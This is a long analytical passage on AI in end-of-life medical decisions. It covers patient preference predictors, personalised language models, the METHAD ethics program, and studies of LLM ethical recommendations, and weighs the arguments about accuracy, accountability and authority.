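Deciding can also harm the surrogate. In one study that Howard and colleagues cite, a third of surrogates for intensive-care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Many in the second group had presumably also lost the patient, so the decision itself is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Still, not knowing what the patient wanted seems to cause much of the distress, and surrogates who feel confident suffer less. Emotional support has had disappointing results. In a trial with families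 of chronically critically ill patients, meetings led by palliative-care specialists did not reduce anxiety or depression and may have made post-traumatic symptoms worse.

### Predicting from similar people

Annette Rid and David Wendler, bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed a statistical solution in 2014, building on an idea that Wendler and others had published in 2007. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various medical situations, and record each person's age, sex, education, religion and other characteristics that correlate with treatment preferences. A model could then estimate what an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would choose.

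Suppose the survey includes 200 women of about Ana's age and background, and 130 of them would refuse continued ventilation if they had her forecast. The predictor would give a 65% chance that Ana would refuse. A real model would estimate the effect of each characteristic separately, because few people would match her on all of them.

Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler had in mind for the prediction. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that the hospital follows unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that the hospital follows unless there is a compelling reason to think the prediction conflicts with the patient's values. The same 65% would only be information for Ana's daughter in the first role, but would nearly determine the decision in the last.

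The prediction depends heavily on what the survey asks. According to *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, most seriously ill patients would not choose treatment if they would survive with severe physical or cognitive impairment. If Ana were certain to be severely disabled, a predictor would therefore probably favour comfort care. But her forecast gives her a one-in-five chance of independence, and researchers can't tell what people would choose given those odds unless they ask.

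### A model trained on one person

Critics objected that a prediction from other people's answers would not reflect the patient's own values. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed adapting a language model to the individual patient. Rid and Wendler were among the co-authors. The model could draw on several kinds of material:

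- the patient's emails, blog posts and social media, along with her past treatment decisions and transcripts of conversations with her doctors
- her answers, while she still had capacity, to questions about imaginary medical situations
- her choices in games or experiments that make people trade one good against another, which may reveal values they find hard to describe
- what her relatives say about her preferences, probably after she has lost capacity
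- survey data from the general population, as a starting point for the personal material

Developers would fine-tune a language model, which is a neural network trained on an enormous number of documents to predict text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller collection, here Ana's, which adjusts some of the network's weights and makes its output more like that collection. Developers can give some material more influence by repeating it. For instance, they might train the model on Ana's health questionnaires five times and on her shopping history once.

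The physician could then type in a question about the ventilator. The model would estimate which treatment Ana would prefer, how strong and certain that preference was, and how she would want others to decide for her.

This last estimate could matter more than the others, because some patients would rather leave the decision to their family. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred their surrogates to decide, but the confidence interval ran from 17% to 90%, so the true share is very uncertain. If Ana shared that preference, a good predictor would return the decision to her daughter.

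Earp and colleagues intended the model to support surrogates and clinicians, ideally with the patient's advance permission. They had not built one in 2024. Their closest precedents were models fine-tuned on academics' writings, including one that convincingly imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers to new questions. Those models reproduced a person's style and arguments, which is quite different from predicting whether that person would want a treatment such as a ventilator.

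### What the tests have found

Georg Starke and colleagues built and tested a predictor that used machine learning, though not a language model. TUM's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, describes data from 1,811 people in Switzerland who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All were over 50, according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*

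The researchers trained three models. The simplest used only demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and the last included richer information about personal preferences. To test each model, they divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and predicted the answers of the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested all five groups. Average accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted better than the participants' partners did.

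*When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast about the study, reports that the partners were about 58% accurate and the simplest model was above 60%. About 800 participants had a partner in the study. Many partners answered "I don't know". If the researchers counted those answers as wrong, the partners might have scored higher had they been made to choose.

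The result is promising, but it covers only one yes-or-no question, and a wish about resuscitation may not reveal much about whether someone would want to spend weeks on a ventilator. The 70.6% accuracy should also be compared with how well a stranger could guess. If 65% of the participants wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would have been right 65% of the time.

The podcast also reports that demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors, ahead of medical history and stated values. This is a problem for the personalised approach, whose appeal depends on learning what is distinctive about a patient. But the survey used set questions, and a patient's own letters might contain more of this information.

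Some evidence for this comes from outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to make a language model answer as each person would. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that an accuracy of "something like 85%" on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

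That comparison is misleading because the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. Participants took the same social survey twice, two weeks apart, and sometimes changed their answers. If they repeated 80% of their answers, a model that scored 85% would have predicted only 68% of their answers correctly (85% of 80%). Surrogates also scored 68% in the 2006 review, but the social survey's questions were harder to guess because they often had more than two possible answers.

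People's preferences can change, which also limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

Testing a predictor is even harder for patients like Ana, who can't confirm the answer. If she recovers, her view may have changed. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* found that patients who had been in neurological intensive care mainly approved of it afterwards if they had recovered well. Survivors' answers about what they would have wanted therefore partly reflect how well they recovered. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are about to lose capacity, and comparing the predictions with what those people say shortly beforehand.

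Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no such predictor had entered real clinical use in the 18 years since the original proposal. They blame the predictors' design more than their ethics or accuracy. In their view, developers have treated predictors as sophisticated copies of advance directives, the documents in which people record their treatment wishes. Such a predictor supplies a few general preferences and ignores the setting, timing and people involved. In Ana's case, the physician could not tell from "no long-term ventilation" whether she would accept two more weeks to see if she improves.

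### Whose reasons does the prediction use?

Some critics think a decision for Ana should rest only on reasons she herself would have accepted. She might have refused ventilation because she valued her independence, but not because 65% of similar women would refuse it. On this view, a prediction based on population data could be correct and still treat her as a member of a group.

Using personal data partly addresses this objection. Earp and colleagues also argue that it helps to know what a person wants even if we don't know why. If a grandfather would refuse treatment whenever his chance of full recovery was below 25%, his family can respect that without understanding his reasoning.

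They add that a language model can give reasons for its prediction. In their example, a model cites an email in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that of Jack's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The family could find the email and consider whether it applies. This is an advantage over a percentage alone, but it depends on the email. A language model can also give a plausible reason that no document supports, which would be of little use to the family.

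Group data raise another problem when injustice has shaped people's preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model that learned this pattern might be accurate on average, but some patients might have chosen differently if they had trusted the hospital, and others might never have shared the group's preference. Leaving race out of the model might not solve the problem, because a postcode can reveal much the same information.

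### Does a correct prediction respect autonomy?

The philosopher Marco Annoni makes the more basic objection that giving someone the treatment she would have chosen is not the same as respecting her autonomy. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument. If acting on presumed values were enough to respect an unconscious patient's autonomy, it should also be enough for a patient who can decide. A doctor could then secretly give her a placebo if he had good reason to think she would approve. Since that would plainly be wrong, Annoni concludes that respect for autonomy requires actual consent. He thinks predictors could still help surrogates honour a patient's identity.

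Earp and colleagues reply that the placebo is wrong because the patient could have been asked. Deceiving that patient overrides a choice she is able to make, while Ana has no present choice to override. They see respect for autonomy as a matter of degree. Acting on the values Ana held, even if someone has to infer them, respects her more than relying on other people's opinions of what is good for her. They also point out that Annoni's standard would count against many accepted practices, such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

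The reply deals with the placebo, but predicting a person's decision is still different from the person making it. Suppose a friend is certain you would lend him your car. If he can reach you, he should ask. If he can't and someone needs to get to hospital, his certainty is a good reason to take the car, but you still haven't given permission. Funer and Hempeler make a similar point by quoting Buchanan and Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A person who signs one makes a decision, while even a perfectly accurate prediction is only evidence of what they would decide.

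It is also unclear whether a predictor should aim for the choice a patient would make or the one that fits her deeper values. Suppose a patient wants to live but would refuse an injection because she is terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues would have the model follow her deeper values and recommend the injection. That seems right in this case, but someone has to decide which of a patient's choices express her values and which express only fear. One physician in a German survey remarked that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate too. Following deeper values also makes accuracy harder to measure. Starke's study tested whether models could predict people's stated choices, so a model that corrected those choices would have scored worse.

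### A convincing stranger

A personalised model might sound like Ana without reflecting her views. Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox criticised the proposal before Starke's team built its own predictor. They warned that a fine-tuned model could revert to the opinions most common in its original training data. Other critics note that small changes in a question's wording can change a language model's answer, and that people often present themselves selectively on social media.

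Earp and colleagues regard the first two problems as technical, since developers can strengthen the influence of personal data and test many wordings of the same question. They argue that people try to make a good impression when they discuss their wishes with doctors or relatives, just as they do on social media, and that anyone could exclude their posts in advance. They accept that only experiments can show whether all this works.

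The danger is greatest when the model has little relevant material. If Ana's emails are mostly about her garden, fine-tuning could reproduce her turns of phrase while the answers about disability still came from the original model. Her daughter might trust the familiar voice more than a percentage, even though it contained less information. One safeguard would be to withhold some of Ana's known decisions from the model and test whether it can predict them. Another would be to have the model report when it has found nothing relevant.

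### Pressure to obey

Critics also worry that surrogates would find it hard to reject a prediction. Ana's daughter might feel that she had to prove the machine wrong when she was already unsure of herself. The worry is reasonable, because people in the trolley experiments often adopted a chatbot's advice and believed they would have reached the same judgement alone.

Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional, explain its limits to families and leave responsibility with the surrogate and the medical team. They point out that surrogates already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors. A disagreement with the predictor might be useful if it led the daughter to notice that she was choosing what she wanted for herself. They concede it could also add to her distress.

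Earp and colleagues printed an anonymous reviewer's objection in their paper. The reviewer argued that even an optional tool might make surrogates feel obliged to use it, especially if staff became upset when a family seemed to depart from the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues agree that this could happen, and they want small, controlled trials to measure the pressure on families before hospitals use predictors widely.

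The reviewer has the stronger argument for now. If the hospital's staff know that a prediction exists, the daughter can't simply ignore it, even if she is formally free to disagree. A strong default would formalize this pressure to follow the prediction.

### What patients, surrogates and physicians want

Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people to imagine that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions. In this survey, cited in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), 78.9% wanted a patient preference predictor to be part of the decision-making process and 15.2% did not.

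Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 Americans who had recently acted as surrogates, making medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one said they would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Some liked having a starting point, and one woman who was deciding for her husband thought it might reassure surrogates that they were "not alone in this mess". But 24 said that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use it, and five feared that someone might use it to deny patients expensive care.

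Patients and surrogates seem to want different things. In earlier research, most patients cared more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their families stress. Several of the surrogates preferred to do what they thought best for the patient, and some felt they already knew what the patient wanted. A patient who wants her family to use a predictor should tell them so, and perhaps choose a different surrogate if they refuse.

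Physicians are warier of such tools. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*. When asked to describe the opportunities and risks in their own words, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned greater objectivity, while 146 feared that decisions would become less human, 55 that physicians would rely on the tool too much, and 46 that its predictions would be wrong.

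The physicians did not reject the idea outright, but wanted to understand how a predictor reached its results and valued ethics consultation by people more highly. One explained that a case discussion lets relatives and staff step back from daily pressures and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient would want it. Another feared discrimination against disabled people, because healthy people often underestimate how good life with a disability can be. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers would reproduce that error.

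### Recording wishes in advance

The simplest way to find out what Ana wanted would have been to ask her before the stroke. Funer and Hempeler think developers should put at least as much effort into tools that help people record their wishes as into tools that predict them. A recorded wish is direct evidence of what a person wanted and, unlike a prediction, is also that person's own decision.

Only about one in three American adults has an advance directive of any kind, and many directives are too vague to help. Funer and Hempeler describe software that addresses some of the reasons for this. The website PREPARE for Your Care helps people explore their values and talk to their families and doctors. The DiAD app simulates what life might be like after an illness and records what the user would want. Registries make the documents easier to find in an emergency, and alerts in health records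 remind doctors to raise the subject. Language models could explain the options in simpler words or point out contradictions in a draft.

Earp and colleagues answer that people have promoted advance planning for decades with limited success. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge the mixed record but blame poor timing, shallow conversations and low uptake, which better software might improve. The studies they cite mostly show that users like web-based tools, learn from them and complete more documents. They don't show that patients later receive the care they asked for.

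Prediction and advance directives can be combined. A predictor could draft a directive while the person still has capacity. She could then correct the draft, which would show where the predictor was wrong, and sign it, which would make it a decision. But the draft could influence her, since Scott Halpern and colleagues found in 2013 that preselected options in advance directives affected the goals that patients chose. It would be safer to ask for her own answers first, then show her the prediction so that she can reconsider any surprising differences.

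### What a prediction would add for Ana

Ana can no longer sign anything, so a predictor could only supplement her daughter's judgement. Suppose the predictor is right 70.6% of the time about cases like hers and the daughter is right 68% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that, before consulting either, we think Ana is equally likely to want treatment or refuse it.

The predictor and the daughter are both right in 0.706 × 0.68 = 48% of cases and both wrong in 0.294 × 0.32 = 9%. They therefore agree in about 57% of cases, and are right in 84% of those, which would substantially reassure the daughter. When they disagree, in the other 43% of cases, the predictor is right only 53% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. A predictor with 90% accuracy would be right in 81% of disagreements, and the daughter would need a good reason to reject its answer.

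Ana's daughter might know something the model does not. Ana's remark after visiting her friend in the nursing home was spoken, so it would not appear in her emails or medical records. The daughter could add it to the model's material, but she would have to remember it correctly and realise that it was relevant. The calculation also gives the predictor too much credit if it and the daughter rely on the same clues, such as Ana's age, because their errors would then tend to coincide and their agreement would be weaker evidence of what Ana would choose.

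Even a perfect predictor of a patient's choices would depend on the forecast it was given. Suppose Ana would refuse treatment with a 20% chance of independence but accept it with a 35% chance. If the physician entered 20% when the correct figure was 35%, the predictor would correctly predict that she would refuse at 20%, and the hospital would stop treatment she would have wanted. With the right forecast, an accurate prediction could largely settle the decision for a surrogate using substituted judgement. Under the best-interest standard, it would be one consideration among several.

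## Whether a machine can judge what is good for a person

Someone still has to weigh a patient's predicted wishes against her pain, her prospects and anything else that affects what is good for her. Researchers have built programs meant to do this. Critics argue that a machine cannot do it properly, or that it should not have the final say even if it can.

In 2006, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen described the earliest program, a prototype that handled one kind of dilemma. When a patient with the capacity to decide refused treatment that would help her, it advised staff whether to accept the refusal or challenge it.

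### How METHAD works

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader program called METHAD, a "medical ethics advisor". It uses three of the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979, which now dominate Western medical ethics: doing good for the patient (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and respecting autonomy. People can apply these principles without first agreeing on a moral theory. The team left out the fourth principle, distributing care fairly (justice), because countries disagree too much about what is fair, so METHAD considers only the individual patient.

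A user first turns the case into numbers by answering up to 20 questions. They cover:

- the patient's present health, and what would happen without the treatment
- how much the treatment might lengthen or improve her life, and how likely that is
- how much it might shorten or worsen her life, and how likely that is
- whether she prefers a longer life or a better one, and how much risk she would accept
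- whether she is an adult, and how far she has decision-making capacity, on a scale of four levels
- how well any advance directive fits the decision, and how well her surrogate knows her wishes

If nobody knows what the patient would want, METHAD is meant to rely on benefits and harms alone. Meier and colleagues call this the best-interest approach and define it as choosing the best clinical outcome by standards that people generally share. That is much narrower than best interest in English law, where Lady Hale told decision-makers to consider a patient's welfare in the widest sense.

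The answers feed into a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a network of concepts joined by arrows. Some concepts are facts about the case, such as the patient's capacity. Others are principles, and one is the recommendation. A positive arrow means more of one thing leads to more of another, and a negative arrow means it leads to less. Each arrow's weight sets the strength of its influence. METHAD's map has 21 concepts and 54 arrows.

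To update a concept, the program takes every arrow that points to it, multiplies the arrow's weight by the value of the concept it comes from, and adds up the results. It then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. A common choice is:

new value = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−total))

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive total gives nearly 1, and a large negative total gives nearly 0. The program repeats this calculation for the whole map until the values settle. The final value of the recommendation is METHAD's score, where 0 means strongly against the treatment and 1 means strongly in favour.

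In a simplified example with invented weights, changing one weight reverses the program's recommendation. A patient with full capacity refuses a life-saving blood transfusion. Suppose the recommendation depends on only two concepts, the medical benefit (value 0.95, weight 3) and her refusal (value 0.9, weight −4). The total is 2.85 − 3.6 = −0.75, which gives a score of 0.32, so the program recommends against the transfusion. If the weight on her refusal were −2, the total would be 1.05 and the score 0.74, and the program would recommend treating her against her will.

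Meier and colleagues set METHAD's weights with a genetic algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with many random sets of weights and keeps the ones whose scores come closest to the ethicists' answers. It combines these into new sets, makes a few random changes, and repeats until the results stop improving.

The ethicists' answers came from 69 cases, most of them in published casebooks. The team rejected court rulings because what is legal is not always ethical, and opinion surveys because they leave out too much clinical detail. If a book gave no answer, the team's own ethicists specified what an ethics committee would most likely decide. The team also added copies of cases with one fact changed so the program could learn which facts matter.

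### How well METHAD matched the ethicists

The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with three different splits. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation to treat. METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of those it had not. Agreement on the unseen cases varied a great deal:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
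|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and the beginning of life | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Ana's case would fall in the second row, but 14 cases are too few for the 83% to be reliable. Counting agreements also hides how far each score was from the ethicists' answer. If their answer was 0.6, a score of 0.45 counted as wrong, although both are close to neutral. If their answer was 1, a score of 0.55 counted as right.

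METHAD's most revealing mistake concerned patients with full capacity who refused very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood. Its early scores for treating them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Patients in the training cases had usually wanted the treatments that would help them, so those cases contained little evidence that a refusal can outweigh a large benefit. The team could correct this only because they already knew the right answer. They added more cases in which autonomy was decisive, and the published agreement on refusals is the highest in the table.

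In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman asks about the 25% of cases in which METHAD and the ethicists disagreed. The study counted every disagreement as METHAD's error, so the 75% figure measures how well the program imitates a group of ethicists, not how often either was right.

METHAD also leaves much of the work to its users, who enter the forecasts and what they know of the patient's preferences. The program then weighs these against each other. It applies the same learned weights to every patient, so a hospital that used it would be adopting the casebooks' weighting of autonomy against harm.

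### Language models on the same kind of problem

Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, compares METHAD with chatbots. His main example is ChatGPT's 2023 answer about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean, although a complication endangers her and the baby. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles and recommended neither course. Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well. But it repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also treated overriding a refusal that endangers only the patient the same as overriding one that also endangers her baby. Like the early METHAD, it gave too little weight to a competent patient's refusal.

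The two programs also differ in how people can check them. Anyone can open METHAD's map and see the weight on autonomy, but METHAD gives no reasons in words. A chatbot does give reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer. Meier would like a tool that gives both a precise score and a justification, and he would leave real decisions to people for now. His comparison is weak evidence about current chatbots, because it rests on one answer from an old model and he helped build METHAD.

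Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, offer much better evidence. They put 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, to 25 US physicians once and to 12 language models ten times each. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, and a typical case split them about 18 to 7. But 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in a typical case, and the models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the options, so Meier's observation that chatbots avoid taking sides may be out of date.

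The comparison with physicians is a little unfair, since each of them answered only once and might have been just as consistent if asked again. The differences in values are more informative. Chandak and colleagues marked each option +1 if it promoted a principle, −1 if it violated the principle and 0 if it did neither. They then found the weights that best explained each decider's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ (weight of principle × difference between the two options' marks)

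When the weights are converted into shares of 100%, the physicians as a group gave autonomy 44%. Eight models were within the range of individual physicians, but the other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6% to 13%. These shares depend on how the options were marked, which is a matter of judgement. When other physicians marked the options again, only two models kept the same full ranking of the four principles, although the models furthest from the physicians were mostly the same ones.

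Models also give different answers to the same dilemma. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 yes-or-no dilemmas. Any two models agreed 79% of the time on average, but all five agreed in only 32 of the 59 cases that every model answered. Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small model that answered yes far less often than the others. The other four still disagreed in 14 cases, or about a quarter. The scenarios were typically 18 words long, and fuller descriptions might have changed how often the models agreed.

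Some models may answer an altered case as if it were the familiar one it resembles. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* describes research in which models including ChatGPT-o1 often did this with well-known ethics cases. Chandak and colleagues found a possible sign of the same problem. When they reversed the ethically important content of a case, three models changed their recommendation only 23% of the time on average. Rewording a case without changing its meaning altered fewer than 9% of answers, so the models did respond to content, but perhaps less than they should have.

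*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) reports that models advising on reproductive ethics often failed to cite any law or ethical rule, even though the researchers accepted any relevant one. A patient might learn that something was wrong without learning why. All these tests used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, and none of the tests followed a real patient.

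### The knowledge argument

Derick Wade, a specialist in neurological rehabilitation, states his position in a title: *Artificial Intelligence algorithms cannot recommend a best interests decision* (2023). The title goes on to allow that algorithms could help by improving forecasts. Wade discusses the Mental Capacity Act, under which, he writes, clinicians should ask whether the patient would accept a treatment plan given its likely long-term outcome. The answer depends on her wishes, her values and whatever else she would have considered. His argument can be reconstructed like this:

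1. A best-interest decision depends on what this patient values and how she would weigh it.
2. An algorithm has information about how similar patients fare, but not about what she values.
3. A recommendation that ignores what she values is not a recommendation about her best interest.

The claim that an algorithm lacks the necessary information is the weakest part of the argument, because people can supply it. METHAD's users enter the patient's preferences, and a language model could read Ana's letters and her daughter's account of the visit to the nursing home. Relatives don't have complete information either, and they often predict a patient's choices wrongly.

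Still, some evidence is available only at the bedside. Somebody had to notice David James's pleasure in seeing his wife and son, for example, and realise that it mattered. A form with 20 questions may have no place for it, and Meier and colleagues admit that METHAD could go wrong by omitting an important factor. A language model can use anything that people write down, but it can't take his pleasure into account if nobody recorded it.

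On a deeper version of the argument, information isn't enough, because the decider might need to have feared or loved something to understand what dependence would mean to Ana. This may well be true of understanding, but it is less clear that accurate judgement requires such experience. Healthy people have feared and loved, yet they still tend to underestimate how good life with a disability can be. A system trained on the accounts of thousands of stroke survivors could correct that error, whereas Ana's daughter may have met only one or two. We could test such a system by checking how often it correctly predicts choices that patients have already made. Wade's argument therefore counts against tools that have little information about the patient, which includes most of today's, but it does not show that a better-informed tool must fail.

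### The no-correct-answer argument

Physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard published a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some kinds of diagnosis, but argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that this choice has no "correct" answer.

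If they are right, machine learning seems to have no correct answers to learn from. A program that detects tumours trains on images that pathologists have labelled, mostly correctly, but a program that weighs a chance of recovery against a risk of suffering would train on somebody's opinions. Meier and colleagues concede that ethical cases rarely have objectively correct solutions, and the physicians' disagreements in Chandak's study suggest the same.

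However, a question can have several acceptable answers and still have wrong ones. In one of METHAD's test cases, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects, although the treatment is very likely to work. Few ethicists would agree to stop, and METHAD recommended continuing. Cases on either side of the zone of parental discretion, which Wilkinson applied to Baby T's case, also have clear answers, and a machine could learn where that zone begins and ends.

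There may also be a right answer for Ana even if no answer is right for everyone. In the earlier calculation, one option was better once we knew how much she would value a severely disabled life and how much the burden of treatment mattered to her. Parsons and Rodman point out that patients' goals differ from those of clinical trials, which is a reason to expect different right answers for different patients, rather than none.

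A program can also show disagreement among physicians. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* describes a system built from intensive-care physicians' choices about fictitious patients. A physician enters details such as age, frailty and the expected burden of suffering, and sees what percentage of colleagues would continue life support, try it for a limited time or withdraw it. For Ana, this would at least present the time-limited trial as an option. But the percentages reflect what physicians would do, which may differ from what she would want.

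The argument does succeed in the middle range, where several options remain acceptable after everyone has learned all they can about the patient, so accuracy cannot decide between them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) gives an example involving scarce treatment. The models in the study rated patients' responsibility for unhealthy habits almost exactly as people did (4.43 against 4.42 out of 5). Most people then gave a kidney to the patient without such habits, while the models overwhelmingly chose at random. We can't say who was wrong without taking a moral position, and some ethicists would side with the models.

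Scoring systems have the same difficulty. *MedConstBench* (2026), a test of how written ethical policies affect models' answers, scores each answer on 12 criteria, three for each of Beauchamp and Childress's principles. Such a test can show whether an answer respects autonomy, but an overall score depends on how much weight someone decides to give autonomy.

The choice also matters more when a machine makes it. A physician who tends to favour aggressive treatment affects only her own patients, and they can ask another physician for a second opinion. If every hospital in a region used the same model, they would all get the same answer to each close question. Chandak and colleagues call this a deployment monoculture. Using several models might help, but someone would have to choose them and decide how to combine their answers.

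### The stake argument

Parsons and Rodman's main claim is that a clinician has to own the risk of acting under uncertainty and answer for what follows. They think this ownership is real only if the clinician reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. They write that a clinician who expects to answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". In their view, AI cannot own the decision, however accurate it becomes.

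This argument combines a claim about accountability with a claim about judgement, which is that people decide better when they have something at stake. Sometimes they do; a physician who will see the family again next week, for example, has a reason to be careful and honest. But a stake can also distort a decision. A physician who fears a lawsuit may continue treatment that does the patient no good, and an insurer that pays for each day of care has a financial reason to end it.

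Judges show that accountability doesn't require a personal stake in the outcome. Mr Justice McKendrick had no personal stake in whether Baby J stayed on a ventilator, and the law would have disqualified him if he had. He was still accountable, because he gave his reasons in public and another court could have reviewed them.

The claim about accountability is more convincing. If Ana's daughter asks why stopping treatment was right for her mother, "the program gave it 0.21" is not an answer. The physician has to give reasons that he understands and accepts, which he can't do if he has only passed on a score. A hospital can vouch for a laboratory machine by showing that its readings are accurate, but there is no such check for a disputed value judgement.

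A machine can still supply the reasons for a decision. If a program flags that everyone has overlooked Ana's religious beliefs, the physician can investigate, agree and take responsibility for the conclusion. Parsons and Rodman's argument rules out a physician who signs without thinking and a decision that nobody answers for, but not good advice from a system that has nothing at stake.

### The authority argument

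*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* accepts that using software for a clinical ethicist's consulting work has clear attractions, because even a small ethics service has to recruit, fund and manage specialists. The separate argument about authority, in its simplest form, is that being good at judging what would benefit someone does not give you the right to decide for them. That right comes from the person, the law, or a relationship the law recognises. A machine has none of these sources of authority, so even a perfect judgement from it would not settle what happens to Ana.

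A financial adviser may know how you should invest your savings, but she can't move the money without your permission. Ana's oldest friend may understand her better than her daughter does, but the hospital would still turn to the daughter unless Ana had appointed the friend. We accept these limits even though they sometimes lead to worse decisions, partly because otherwise people would have to argue about who knows best each time a decision had to be made.

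One reply is that people can grant a machine authority. Ana could have signed a document asking the hospital to follow a particular program if she lost capacity, and her wish would deserve some respect for the same reason as her choice of a surrogate. Existing law may not allow this. In England, for example, a person can give a lasting power of attorney over her health care only to another individual. Legislators could change that, and some systems already act for people with their permission in less serious matters. So the argument shows only that a machine would need to be granted authority.

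Accuracy still matters in deciding whether to give a program authority. Courts can replace a surrogate who plainly disregards a patient's interests, and a legislature would be reckless to give authority to an unreliable program. But evidence that a program is accurate is only a reason to give it authority, just as excellent references are a reason to hire someone but don't give her the job.

The argument is also a weak objection to advice from machines. A machine, like a nurse or a neighbour, needs no special right to point out a consideration. But advice can acquire authority in practice if families or staff hesitate to contradict it.

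### The case for machine judgement

People make these decisions less well than the critics sometimes imply. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in US health spending better than any other single factor, including patients' preferences. Ana's treatment could therefore depend more on which physician was on duty than on anything about her. Ethics committees can help with hard cases, but Meier notes that they require a lot of labour and sometimes involve long waits.

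*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that risks such as bias and inaccuracy are not enough to rule out a system, because existing practice has risks too. The paper is right to compare the two. If a program would mislead one family in ten, we need to know how many families would be misled without it.

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, apply this reasoning to preference predictors. They argue that predictors could make best-interest decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even granting what they consider an implausibly strong version of the objection that such predictions are too impersonal. Intensive-care units make many such decisions, so even a modest improvement could help many patients. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, also thinks that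 benefits other than autonomy matter ethically.

The move to the best-interest standard is clever because that standard does not require a decision to be the patient's own. If Ana had left no clue about her wishes, what most people in her position value would be reasonable evidence of what is good for her. Her physician already reasons roughly this way when he assumes she would rather not be in pain.

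The objection that prediction is impersonal still has some force. Using a predictor whose only inputs were Ana's age, 71, and her stroke would come close to judging her merely by her age and condition, which English law forbids. General evidence should also count for less as the family learns more about her wishes and values.

Accuracy matters most of the three promised benefits. A program could be consistent by making the same mistake about every patient. Speed would help in an emergency, but Ana's daughter has days and may need them. Accuracy is also the hardest to demonstrate, because researchers would need an independent way to tell which best-interest decisions were right.

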